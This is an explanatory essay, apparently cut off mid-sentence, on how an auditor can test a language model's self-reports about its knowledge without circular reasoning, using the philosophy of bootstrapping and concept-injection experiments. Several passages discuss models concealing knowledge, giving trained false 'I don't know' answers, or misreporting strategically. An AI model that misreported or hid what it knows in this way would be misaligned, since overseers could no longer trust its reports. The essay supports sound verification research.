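# Testing whether an AI model's reports about its own knowledge can be trusted, without assuming that they can

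## Reports about knowledge and the circle in testing them

In research on language models, a self-report is a statement that a model makes about itself. A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of human writing to predict how text continues, and then train further to answer questions. Most of its output is about the world. "The Thirty Years' War ended in 1648" is a claim about history, but "I know when the Thirty Years' War ended" is a claim about the model, so a history book alone isn't enough to check it. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the model who has to decide how far to rely on its self-reports, needs a way to tell when such claims are true.

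The philosopher Robert Long notes in his annotated reading list *Internal experience machines* that some of the earliest work on the subject dealt with confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that the larger models of the day were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that newer models were systematically overconfident, though better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they could not. More capable models often did no better on either measure. The models' reports therefore carried some information, but researchers could not have learned how much from the reports alone.

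### Four kinds of report

Suppose a user asks a model about a little-known nineteenth-century composer. The model might report whether it knows something ("I know when he was born") or how sure it is ("I'm about 70 percent sure it was 1843"). It might also report what it knows ("I have his dates and two of his operas, nothing about his teachers") or whether it is withholding anything ("That is everything I have on him").

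These reports call for different checks. If the model claims to know the birth year, the auditor can ask for the year and look it up. Checking "70 percent sure" takes a large batch of such reports. Three in ten should come with wrong answers, so a single wrong year does not refute the report. Checking a report of what the model knows about a topic takes many questions around the edges of that topic. The claim to have told everything is the hardest to check, because a model that is holding back behaves much like one with nothing to add.

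Self-reports are attractive mainly because they could save work. A user who had to verify every answer would hardly need the model, but a dependable "I don't know" would tell her which answers to verify. Reports about withholding could help an evaluator judge whether a low score reflects the model's real ability, since a test measures only what the model shows. On some subjects, almost no other evidence exists. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, defended interviews with models about consciousness on roughly these grounds in 2025. According to the summary in *Internal experience machines*, it found the answers insufficient as evidence but worth collecting as one input among many, because they can reveal warning signs.

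### Sentences with nothing behind them

Human writing is full of people admitting that they are unsure or swearing that they have told all they know. A model trained to continue such writing can produce the same sentences without any inner check. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "I am uncertain about this answer." A model that writes this may only be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which people express doubt in similar contexts, without monitoring its own state.

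This is hard to spot because the borrowed sentence can be true. People hedge about obscure composers, and models tend to be less accurate about them, so a model that copied human hedging would often hedge where it should. For this reason, Lindsey separates accuracy from grounding in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A grounded report depends on the state it describes. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for such systems) because its training taught it to, without having inspected anything. If engineers changed the design but left the training text alone, the model would presumably still call itself a transformer.

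### Wrong about itself, or misreporting

A model's report about itself can be false in two ways. The model may be wrong about its own state, or it may represent that state correctly but misreport it, either because it is withholding the true answer or because the information gets distorted as the model puts it into words.

*Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025, as listed in *Internal experience machines*) offers some evidence on how a model could be wrong about what it knows. It suggests that a model uses one mechanism to judge whether something is familiar and a separate one to retrieve information about it. If the first worked without the second, a composer's name could register as familiar while the model retrieved nothing about his life. If the model then said "I know when he was born", it would simply be mistaken.

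Training can also open a gap between what a model does and what it can report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) measures how faithfully models describe a new decision behaviour as they learn it. Faithful description emerged much later than the behaviour, so a model questioned in between would have given a poor description of a skill it already had. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had improved moderately to 0.92 and faithfulness had risen sharply to 0.83, with no explicit training for self-report. In a comparison across sizes, every model eventually reached a decision score of about 0.9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover the moderate faithfulness it had started with.

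A mismatch of that sort does not alone show which failure caused it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) partly separates the possible causes. It compares models' self-descriptions with measurements of the same models, and finds that the descriptions fit other models about as well as the model that gave them. To test whether the models had the right answer and suppressed it, the researchers used deniable forms of question, meant to remove any pressure to withhold or to look good. They found that suppression was real but limited to particular cases, and that removing it did not restore self-knowledge. Forcing a choice between two options helped only where a model had answered a direct question with a denial. Withholding therefore does not seem to explain most of the problem. In one experiment, however, the self-assessments did carry a signal, but its direction varied from model to model, which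 the paper attributes to distortion at the reporting stage.

A model that has correct information but misreports it can produce the same false sentence, word for word, as a model that has no correct information to report. The difference matters for what the auditor does next, because rewarding frankness might help with the first model but will do little for the second.

### Asking a man whether he is honest

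Self-reports therefore need checking, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, calls for checking them against "additional, independent evidence". It is easy to break this requirement without noticing, because the easiest way to get more evidence about a model is to talk to it more.

The objection to proceeding that way goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he compared trying to prove by reasoning that our reason does not deceive us to trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that asking is useless because the man would say he was honest whether or not he was. Reid was criticizing Descartes, who had raised the doubt that his faculties might deceive him and then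 used those same faculties to argue that they did not. Reid asked why, if our faculties are deceptive, they could not deceive us in this argument too.

Testing a source by its record of successes can also be circular, though less obviously than asking the man outright. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines this track-record argument for sight and the other senses. Someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there is one. Someone else believes that there is a tree in the yard, and there is. A person who compiles a long, carefully chosen list of such cases finds that 97 percent of the beliefs were true and concludes that sense perception is reliable. But somebody had to look to establish that the goldfinch was there, so the argument relies on the same sense perception it is meant to test.

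The argument does not contain its conclusion among its premises. That would be logical circularity, as in "p, therefore p", and anyone can see it on the page. Alston's premises are all about finches and trees, and they do support the conclusion. The circle lies in the arguer's right to assert them. Challenged on any one of them for long enough, she would have to fall back on the reliability of her senses, which is what she set out to show, and a person who doubted the conclusion would have no reason to grant her the premises. Alston calls this epistemic circularity: supporting the reliability of a source with premises that one accepts only because the source supplied them. (He also thought that an argument with this defect could sometimes justify its conclusion, which others dispute.)

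Alston traces the circle to our situation as human beings. A creature with another way of finding out about goldfinches could make the same argument without circularity. We have only sense perception for this, and he calls a source of that kind basic. An auditor is better off than Descartes was, because a model's self-reports are not a basic source for her. She can also use her own eyes, reference books, the model's behaviour on other tasks and sometimes its internals. If she still tests the self-reports in a circular way, it is usually because that was quicker.

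### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel gave the most discussed example of such a shortcut in 2000. As Titelbaum (2010) retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*, a driver named Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable or unreliable. Each day she goes through three steps.

1. The gauge reads "F". (She sees this.)
2. The tank is full. (She takes this from the gauge.)
3. So the reading matches the tank.

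On another day the gauge reads a quarter, and she concludes in the same way that it was right. After many days she notes that the reading has matched the tank every time and infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means building a track record for a source by letting it confirm its own readings. Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge and Roxanne's eyes are both reliable, so on that view she seems entitled to every step, even though she has learned nothing about her gauge.

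A real record of this kind would be strong evidence that the gauge is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines Roxanne continuing for ten days with a gauge that has five possible readings. A gauge that gave readings at random would be right on all ten days about once in ten million tries. So if she knew that the gauge had made no errors, she could hardly go on doubting it. The inference from the record to the gauge's reliability is fine, but the record itself has not been genuine since step 2 on the first day.

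Suppose an auditor tests a model instead of the gauge. She asks it 100 questions to which she does not know the answers. Each time, the model reports that it knows the answer and gives one. She then asks whether that answer was right, and the model replies that it was. She records each yes as a success, so her table shows 100 successes out of 100, and the model's reports about its own knowledge appear accurate.

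The tester saw the model claim to know the answer to each of the 100 questions, but her only evidence that these claims were correct is that the model said so. A few lines of code that print "I know this" after every question and "Yes" after every follow-up would get the same perfect score.

### When a source vouches for itself

A gauge can only show the fuel level, but a quiz can also include questions about the model's own reports. Barnett calls this more direct route self-verification and distinguishes it from bootstrapping. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes", and believes it.

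Raymond's procedure is poor, but unlike Roxanne's it could have produced an unfavorable answer, because a fool might have said no. If there are only knights and fools, 100 of each, then all the knights and about 50 of the fools will say yes. About 100 of every 150 islanders who say yes are therefore knights, so hearing a "yes" should raise Raymond's confidence from one half to two thirds. This small gain disappears if there are also 100 knaves, who all say yes because the correct answer is no. Of the 250 islanders who now claim to be knights, 100 are always right, 100 are always wrong and 50 guess, so their average reliability is one half, the same as before Raymond asked.

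The value of a report therefore depends largely on whether an unreliable source would have given a different one. A model that guessed at random when asked "Are you withholding anything?" would sometimes answer "yes". A model that had learned in training to hide something would answer "no", and so would a model with nothing to hide. In the quiz, the model verifies itself each time it says "Yes, that was right", and adding up these replies in a table is bootstrapping. The auditor learns nothing from a model that always confirms its answers, but she would have learned something if it had sometimes replied "No, I got that one wrong", because the claim to know and the retraction cannot both be right.

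Barnett argues that both procedures make the same general mistake of trusting a questionable source more than the evidence allows. This is a mistake on any subject, including the source's own reliability. A listener should trust a source no more than its expected reliability, his term for its average reliability across the possibilities the listener takes seriously. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the model's claims to know are always right and that they are right half the time. She should then be 75 percent confident in each claim. She should also expect that either all 100 claims are correct or about 50 are, and she can't tell which from her transcript. By recording 100 successes in her table, she rules out the second possibility without any evidence against it.

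### Tests that cannot be lost

Titelbaum faults the investigation as a whole. He defines a no-lose investigation as one in which someone starts without justification for a claim, knows in advance that nothing she finds will count against it, and knows that if the claim is true she will end up with justification for it. He argues that no correct theory of evidence should allow this, except in a few unusual cases such as memory loss. For an audit, it is enough to define a no-lose test as one that would have favoured the source whether or not the source was reliable. The 100-question quiz is a no-lose test if the auditor can foresee that the model will stand by its answers.

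He illustrates the point with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is false. Every story the jester tells is accurate, but the king learns nothing about the rumour, because his order would have produced convincing stories either way. Developers can end up in the same position if training rewards a model for sounding sure of what it knows, because its confidence is then not evidence that it knows it.

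A source can in fact be bound to pass a test without the test being no-lose. Titelbaum contrasts no-lose tests with drilling for oil at a spot where there is oil. The drill was certain to strike it, but for all the driller knew, the hole might have come up dry. Similarly, a model that knows the answers to 100 questions will pass a properly marked quiz, and its pass still counts as evidence.

Asking more questions does not fix a no-lose test, because the flaw is already present in a single reading. Titelbaum describes a variant in which Roxanne knows beforehand that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so one "match" is enough for her to conclude that it is reliable.

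Repeating the question can expose some unreliable reports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes, among its validation procedures, a test of whether self-reports stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A report that switches between "I know this" and "I don't" under such rewording gives reason to doubt it, but a stable report can also be inaccurate. The self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves* were highly consistent, with reliability scores of 0.8 to 0.95, yet they described other models about as well as the models that gave them.

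Asking a copy of the model is equivalent to asking the same model again. The copy has the same learned parameters, so it would make the same mistakes, apart from chance variation in its answers. Alston considers the human counterpart, in which a second person checks whether the goldfinch is there, and remarks that this "hardly changes the logic of the situation", since the second person is also using her eyes. A copy is a weaker check than a second person, who at least has different eyes. A copy given a reference book could check the answer, but the independent evidence would come from the book.

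Roxanne can escape the circle by using a dipstick, which gives her an independent check. Titelbaum complains that philosophers recommend such checks but say very little about what makes them independent. He tentatively suggests that a check should be able to give the investigator bad news if there is any. Some checks on models meet that condition. If a model claims that a particular internal feature drives its answer, researchers can switch the feature off and see whether the answer changes, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends. The auditor with the 100 questions can look up the answers, and she doesn't know beforehand whether she will find that the model got 97 right or 55. However, no book lists what a model contains, so to test the claim "that is everything I have on him" she will have to devise an independent check herself.

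## The ambitious aim, the modest aim and default trust

An auditor who has found an independent check still has to decide whom it should convince. She may only want to convince herself, or she may have to answer a colleague who thinks a model's statements about itself are worthless. Evidence that satisfies her may not convince him, because he may not accept everything she assumed in collecting it.

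### Two ways of answering a sceptic

Philosophers face a similar choice when they argue with sceptics about the senses. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) imagines a sceptic who holds that experience gives us no reason to believe anything about our surroundings. Pryor concedes that perception never makes us certain, and that all our present experiences could in principle be false. He then distinguishes two ways of replying.

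The ambitious project is to refute the sceptic using only premises that the sceptic allows. The modest project is to establish to our own satisfaction that we can know, for example, that there is a hand in front of us, so we may use premises that the sceptic would refuse. We still have work to do, because the sceptic can argue from premises that we find plausible ourselves, and we have to figure out which of them to give up. Pryor pursues the modest project and calls the prospects for the ambitious one "somewhat dim".

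Pryor does not discuss machines, so applying his distinction to a model's self-reports extends it. In an audit, the ambitious aim is to show that the reports are reliable using only premises that someone who doubts them would grant. The modest aim is to satisfy the auditor that they are reliable, using tests that the reports could have failed and premises that she has reason to accept, though a determined doubter might not. Pryor's modest project does not require such tests, but an audit does, because without them an easily satisfied auditor could settle for the quiz in which the model marked its own answers.

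Neither aim allows a report to serve as its own evidence, because the doubter would not accept it and the auditor would be reasoning in a circle. The aims differ in whose premises count, and therefore in how much a successful audit establishes. If an ambitious audit succeeds, everyone who granted its premises has reason to accept the result, even if they began by distrusting the model. If a modest audit succeeds, the auditor has reason to rely on the reports to some degree, but the doubter can still reasonably disagree.

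The ambitious aim is more achievable in an audit than against Pryor's sceptic. That sceptic doubts all sensory evidence at once, which leaves almost no shared premises to argue from. Someone who doubts a model's self-reports usually still accepts encyclopaedias, arithmetic and the developers' training records. The auditor should agree with him before the test on which premises they both accept. If he then withdraws each premise once it counts against him, his doubt is no longer about language models, and no experiment on a model will resolve it.

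### Knowledge that comes too easily

In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen identified a problem with believing a source until something goes wrong. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes a principle from his work that he labelled KR: a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. Many theories of knowledge, including reliabilism, reject KR, and Cohen argued that rejecting it makes some knowledge far too easy to get.

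*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses Cohen's example, which is set in a furniture store. Cohen's son wants a red table, and they find one that looks red. The boy worries that it may be a white table with red lights shining on it. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not a white table under red lights. He has dismissed his son's worry without checking the lighting. An auditor could reason in the same way about a model. The model reports that it knows when the composer was born, so it knows, and therefore it is not merely repeating a phrase that people use.

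KR as it stands does not prevent this, because it leaves open which piece of knowledge has to come first. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone could claim to learn both what the source tells her and that the source is reliable at the same moment, when all her beliefs finally fit together. She might have reached that point through exactly the same circular steps. To rule them out, the principle must require her to know that the source is reliable *before* she learns anything from it.

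That stronger demand leads to the problem of the criterion. Suppose we can know that a source's statements are true only if we first know that the source is reliable, and can know that it is reliable only if we first know that some of its statements are true. We could check those statements against a second source, but the same demand applies to that source and to any source we use to check it. Because we have a limited number of sources, we eventually return to one we have already used. We would then have to know already that it was reliable in order to find out that it was. The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics concluded that we should suspend judgement.

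Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to this problem. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) still asks why one should not be able to use a legitimate method to certify its own legitimacy. An auditor can proceed without a general solution by requiring prior, independent evidence of reliability only for the model's self-reports, while trusting her eyes and her reference books without such evidence. Most people who doubt models would accept ending the regress there, but she still has to explain to them why she requires this evidence for the model and not for her eyes.

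### Having good grounds and convincing a doubter

Part of the disagreement about circular arguments is over what "show" means. Alston held that a track-record argument for perception could justify its conclusion even though it is circular. On his principle, a person is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her if the belief arises from her experience in the usual way and she has no overriding reason to reject it. She does not first need to be justified in believing that perception is reliable, so her beliefs about trees and goldfinches can support that conclusion.

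Alston later admitted that the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. If the practice is reliable, its own record can show that it is. This conditional can't help us decide which sources to trust, because it holds for reliable and unreliable sources alike.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Alston's position by distinguishing two senses of "showing". In the epistemic sense, someone shows that a claim is true if she has a good argument for it from premises she has justification for believing. In the dialectical sense, she has to show it *to* somebody, which takes an argument her audience regards as sound. If Alston is right, a circular argument might succeed in the epistemic sense, but it cannot succeed in the dialectical sense with someone who doubts the source.

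The modest aim requires the auditor to have good grounds, and the ambitious aim also requires her to have something to say to the doubter. Suppose she marks a model's answers against an accurate reference book, and a colleague rejects the result because he thinks the book is full of errors. His mistake about the book does not weaken her evidence. Agreement would not make up for a lack of evidence either. Two enthusiasts might easily persuade each other with the self-marked quiz, but they still wouldn't have good grounds. Roxanne, the driver who tested her fuel gauge against its own readings, had no opponent to convince, but she still learned nothing about whether the gauge was accurate.

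### Trust without prior proof

Someone who finds all this testing excessive can appeal to default trust, which means accepting what a source says unless there is reason to doubt it, without first establishing that the source is reliable. People trust their own eyes and memories this way. Reid took it as a first principle that our faculties are reliable, and he thought we know this directly by common sense.

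Alston supports the policy with an argument about where demands for proof should end. Suppose that seeing what looks like a tree justifies an observer in believing there is a tree only if she is also justified in believing that such experiences are generally accurate. We can then ask why the experience and the extra belief should be enough together. By the same reasoning, she would also need to be justified in believing that this combination is reliable, and so on. At some point she has to accept a condition as sufficient without proving that it is, and Alston asks why she should not do so at the start.

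Pryor builds a theory of perception on this thought and calls it dogmatism, without meaning the word as a criticism. When someone has the experience of a light ahead, that experience gives her a reason to believe there is one, and this reason does not rest on her reasons for believing anything else. The justification is prima facie, meaning it holds unless further evidence defeats it, and she need not be able to argue for it. Pryor quotes the philosopher Robert Audi, who compares her to a little child with a good character who cannot defend it against attack.

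The argument may apply to testimony as well as sight. Reid counted testimony among our basic sources of belief, alongside perception and memory, and most of what anyone knows comes from people whose reliability they never examined. If we should believe a stranger who says "I know the way to the station" until we have reason to doubt him, it might seem that we should treat a model that says "I know when he was born" the same way. This is a serious argument for taking self-reports at face value, and it requires no theory of how models work.

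Pryor would not take it that far, because his theory covers only what an experience itself presents, such as a light or a solid surface. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" may believe at once that the tank is empty, but her justification also depends on what she knows about cars and gauges. The same applies to a model's report. Under Pryor's theory, an auditor can trust her eyes that the words "I know when he was born" are on her screen, but she needs background knowledge to judge whether they are true of the model.

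### Wright's objection

Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, attacks default trust more generally. He imagines someone who believes a claim because a stranger told him so and he has no reason to think the stranger untruthful or mistaken. A questioner asks whether he considers it reasonable to believe strangers on such matters. The believer answers that he does not need a view about that. Wright finds this answer irresponsible because, once somebody has raised the issue, the believer must either take a stand on whether strangers deserve belief or stop claiming to have good grounds.

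A defender of default trust can point to young children. Wright's example is six-year-old Sophie, who sees that her bedroom is untidy. She surely has good grounds for believing it, although she has never considered whether her eyes work properly. Wright suggests that her innocence may make this acceptable. Once she can understand how her eyes could mislead her, she may also acquire a duty to consider whether they do. An auditor of language models lacks that innocence, because she began the audit knowing that the models' reports might be empty.

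Wright's most awkward case for the dogmatist is a drug trial. Half the participants take a pill that temporarily inverts their colour vision and half take a placebo, but nobody knows who took which. A participant looks at a wall that appears red. She has no more reason to think that her colour vision is faulty than that it is fine, yet she cannot conclude that the wall is red. Before she heard of the trial, she also had no evidence either way about her colour vision, but the dogmatist says that her experience was enough then. Wright asks why evenly balanced evidence should undermine her trust in her colour vision when having no evidence did not. If she had needed independent warrant for that trust all along, the puzzle would disappear, because learning of the trial would have removed the warrant.

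Wright also gives an argument about probability that he credits to Stephen Schiffer. Suppose that an auditor reads "I know when he was born" and becomes 90 percent confident that the model knows. If she is consistent, then before reading the sentence she must have thought there was at most a 10 percent chance that a model which wrote it would not know. Her trust therefore depends on a prior estimate of how often models write such sentences without knowing, even if she never made that estimate explicit. This contradicts the dogmatist's claim that she needs no prior view on the matter.

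Wright's own alternative is entitlement, an unearned right to take certain things for granted because no inquiry could begin without them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may show only that trusting our senses is practical, which a sceptic never denied. Alston once defended trust in basic sources of belief on explicitly practical grounds, because we could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all. Even if that argument is enough for eyesight, it gives little support for trusting a language model's self-reports, which an auditor can easily ignore. This is one reason for her to trust her eyes by default but not the model's reports.

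### Why the default lapses for language models

The other reason applies whether or not dogmatism is correct. Everyone in this debate agrees that some reasons to doubt a source, called defeaters, remove any trust it had by default. Pryor lists several kinds, including evidence that the belief is false, that the senses are malfunctioning, or that perception cannot settle the matter in the circumstances. Another kind is evidence that "explains away" the appearance, by accounting for it without supposing that things are as they appear.

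The training of language models is evidence of this last sort, because a model can learn sentences about knowing and doubting from human text whether or not they are true of the model. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) makes the same argument about reports of desires and consciousness, and concludes that existing self-reports should not count as evidence about a model's internal states.

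Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced some of these sentences to their origin by following two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 checkpoints of their initial training, and OLMo 2 through the later stages that turned it into an assistant. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the initial training text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. When she removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the trained models largely went back to describing themselves as they had before. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the sentences were mostly about what the model is, so the result does not transfer directly to a large current model that says it knows a date. It does show that training can give a model a self-description that depends more on the format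 of the conversation than on any state of the model.

Pryor counts only ordinary evidence as a defeater, the kind that scientists and people in everyday life use. The bare possibility of a deceiving demon does not qualify. But if someone saw a ticker tape with the words "You are a brain in a vat" run across the bottom of her visual field, she would need to rule that possibility out without begging the question before she could trust her eyes again. A model's training on human text is the same kind of evidence as the ticker tape. It is a documented fact about how developers build these systems, and it gives a specific reason to think that a model could produce reports about its own knowledge without having the knowledge they express.

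Michael Bergmann, who defends some circular reasoning in the tradition of Reid, grants that a circular argument cannot remove a defeater (a reason to give up a belief). If a woman doubts her colour vision, she cannot restore her trust by looking at more colours, because she has the same reason to doubt those observations. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann replies that people do not have such doubts about their faculties, so they rarely need circular beliefs to answer them. With language models, the doubt is present from the start, and asking a model more questions about itself only produces more statements that are in doubt.

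The defeater gives the auditor a definite reason to suspend judgement about the reports, but no reason to assume that they are false. The participant in the drug trial is in roughly the same position. An independent check could restore the auditor's trust, just as the participant could look up which pill she took.

### What a defender could reply

A defender of the reports could point out that people also learn to talk about their minds from others. A child picks up "I'm not sure" from her parents, and nobody concludes that she is never unsure. This is a good reply, because words learned from others can still describe a speaker's state if her use of them has come to depend on that state. Parents can correct a child who says "I know" and then gets the answer wrong, and developers can correct a model in a similar way. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* proposes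 training models to introspect, and considers reliable self-reports possible in principle. But an auditor still has to test whether such training has worked in a particular model.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) go further and argue that language models may have genuine introspective abilities, possibly better than those of humans. They discuss the objections that training text gives a model no direct way to gain self-knowledge and that later training distorts self-reports. Even if they are right that models may have such abilities, an auditor reading a particular model's report still cannot tell whether introspection produced it.

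Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people doubt models inconsistently. Users argue with models, accept their corrections and cite them on matters of fact, treating them as informants rather than instruments. Many of the same users then dismiss anything a model says about its inner states. Petruzella thinks this difference needs a principled reason, and that users often have only a convenient one. There is a fairly good reason to trust a model's reports about its own knowledge less than its statements about the world. Its training text gives the dates of the Thirty Years' War many times, but does not list what that particular model will retain after training. Petruzella mainly objects to dismissing reports about feelings and consciousness, and he notes that researchers already take reports of uncertainty seriously. He asks for a fair evaluation of what models say,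 which a well-designed audit would provide, and does not promise that their reports will deserve much confidence.

Šekrst also describes a "credibility trap". If developers train a model to deny something about itself, its denials become suspect, and training it to affirm the same thing or to express uncertainty only makes those reports suspect instead. This doubt applies to every possible report, which is a reason to test them all rather than to dismiss the doubt as too general. Šekrst argues that trained denials are no more admissible as evidence than trained affirmations. By the same reasoning, "I don't know" deserves no more default trust than "I know", though cautious auditors may overlook this. "I don't know" sounds like an admission, but a model that developers trained to be modest might say it about things it could answer perfectly well.

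*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends one version of the circular argument. It agrees that calling a witness reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic, but argues that his testimony can be a fair basis for judging him if there is a lot of it and the listener examines it critically. A long testimony gives an unreliable witness many chances to contradict himself, and an auditor can look for such contradictions in a model's reports. But consistency alone does not show that a model is right, whether across a long testimony or across rewordings of a question.

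### One question under the two aims

The case for doubt is strongest when a model may have chosen its report strategically. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that behavioural tests can expose a system that falsely claims it can tell two things apart, but cannot refute one that falsely claims it can't. A system without the ability will fail a suitable test on both things, because it cannot get both right. A system with the ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

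An auditor can catch a false "I know" by asking for the answer, but she may never catch a false "I don't know" from behaviour alone. To answer someone who suspects that the model is hiding knowledge, she needs other evidence, such as a record of what researchers trained into the model, or she can look inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests replacing a fact the model has recalled with a different one partway through its processing, to see whether the output changes as it should if the model's account of itself is correct. If she has only the modest aim, she may assume that the model has no motive to hide, for example, the birth years of minor composers, provided that she has some reason to think so.

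The table shows what each aim would require when the question is whether a model that says "I don't know" about a person's birth year really lacks the answer.

| | Ambitious aim | Modest aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted premises** | Only what the doubter grants, such as the transcripts, the arithmetic and the researchers' records of which facts they trained into the model | The same, and also assumptions that the auditor has reason to accept, for instance that the model is not concealing trivia and that repeated wrong answers to reworded questions mean it lacks the fact |
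| **A passing result** | Researchers invent a list of people and train in birth years for a randomly chosen half. The model says "I don't know" about nearly all the others and almost none of that half | When the auditor presses for an answer after "I don't know", the model seldom gives the right year. After "I know", it usually does |
| **The conclusion it licenses** | For facts planted in this way, the model's denials depend on whether it has the fact. Anyone who granted the premises has reason to agree | The auditor has good reason to treat "I don't know" as a sign of a missing answer on questions like these. A doubter who suspects concealment can still reject this |

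## The ambitious position: planting a state and seeing whether the model reports it

To convince a colleague who gives no weight to a model's self-reports, an auditor needs to check them against evidence that doesn't come from those reports. She can get this evidence by causing the internal state herself. She can switch on a particular pattern of activity inside the model in some trials but not others, and record which trials had it. She can then ask the model about the pattern and check its answers against her record.

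The experiment also addresses the colleague's suspicion that the model only repeats sentences from human writing. The model gets exactly the same words in every trial, so borrowed sentences should appear equally often with and without the pattern. If the model answers "yes" more often when the pattern is there, the pattern has affected the answer. The colleague can accept this without trusting anything the model says. The model can also fail the test, since guessing or always answering "yes" would produce a visibly poor score.

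### How concept injection works

The usual way to plant a state is concept injection, in which researchers add a known pattern to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through several dozen layers in sequence, and at each layer the model represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record and change these numbers while the model runs. Lindsey's experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* had five steps.

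1. He derived a pattern for a word such as "bread". He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. From these he subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder, called a concept vector, represents what is particular to bread.
2. He added the vector at one layer while the model read a new prompt and wrote its reply. If *h* stands for the activations at that layer, *v* for the vector and *α* for the strength he chose, the model carried on with *h* + *αv* in place of *h*.
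3. The new prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.
4. He ran the same prompt without adding anything, to see how often the model raised a false alarm.
5. Another language model marked the replies. A reply succeeded if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and said yes before naming it.

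It matters whether the model reports the injection before or after the injected word appears, because a model can learn about its state by reading its own output. In one reply, after Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model denied any injected thought, the word appeared in the middle of the next sentence, and only then did the model report an injection. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

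### Lindsey's four criteria and his results

Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The first two are accuracy and grounding. The third is internality, which means the state must influence the report inside the model, without passing through words the model has already written. The fourth is a metacognitive representation, which means the model must have registered that it is in the state before or while reporting it.

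He explains this last condition with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is true, but the model may not have recognized the thought before saying the word. Lindsey tested for metacognitive representation only indirectly, by asking whether the model noticed an injected thought, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes".

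He tried this on nine Claude models made by Anthropic, the AI company where he works. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of them, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. If the true false alarm rate were 3 percent, that would happen only about one time in twenty.

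The models still failed on most trials. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, the model denied noticing anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Stronger injections helped only up to a point, after which the concept took over the reply or the text became garbled. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 out of 100.

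### Why noticing is better evidence than naming

Even when researchers cause a state in a model and the model reports it correctly, the report may not depend on the state. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out that the intervention can produce the correct report by another route, which they call causal bypassing. For instance, training a model to take risks might separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker, and that description would be accurate even if it did not depend on the model's tendency to take risks. Concept injection is the only experiment Morris and Plunkett know of that effectively rules out causal bypassing. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), their reasoning is that the vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection.

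That reasoning applies to the model's "yes" but not to its naming of the concept. Adding the bread vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread whatever the question, and researchers often use such vectors to do this, which they call steering. A model could therefore name the concept correctly just because the injection made it more likely to say the word.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured separately how often a model reports an injection and how often it correctly names the injected concept. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models whose internals are open to outside researchers, and used 821 concepts instead of Lindsey's 50. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither reported one in the control trials (30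 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The rate of correct naming was much lower, at most 13.9 percent for Qwen and 12.9 percent for Llama at any layer.

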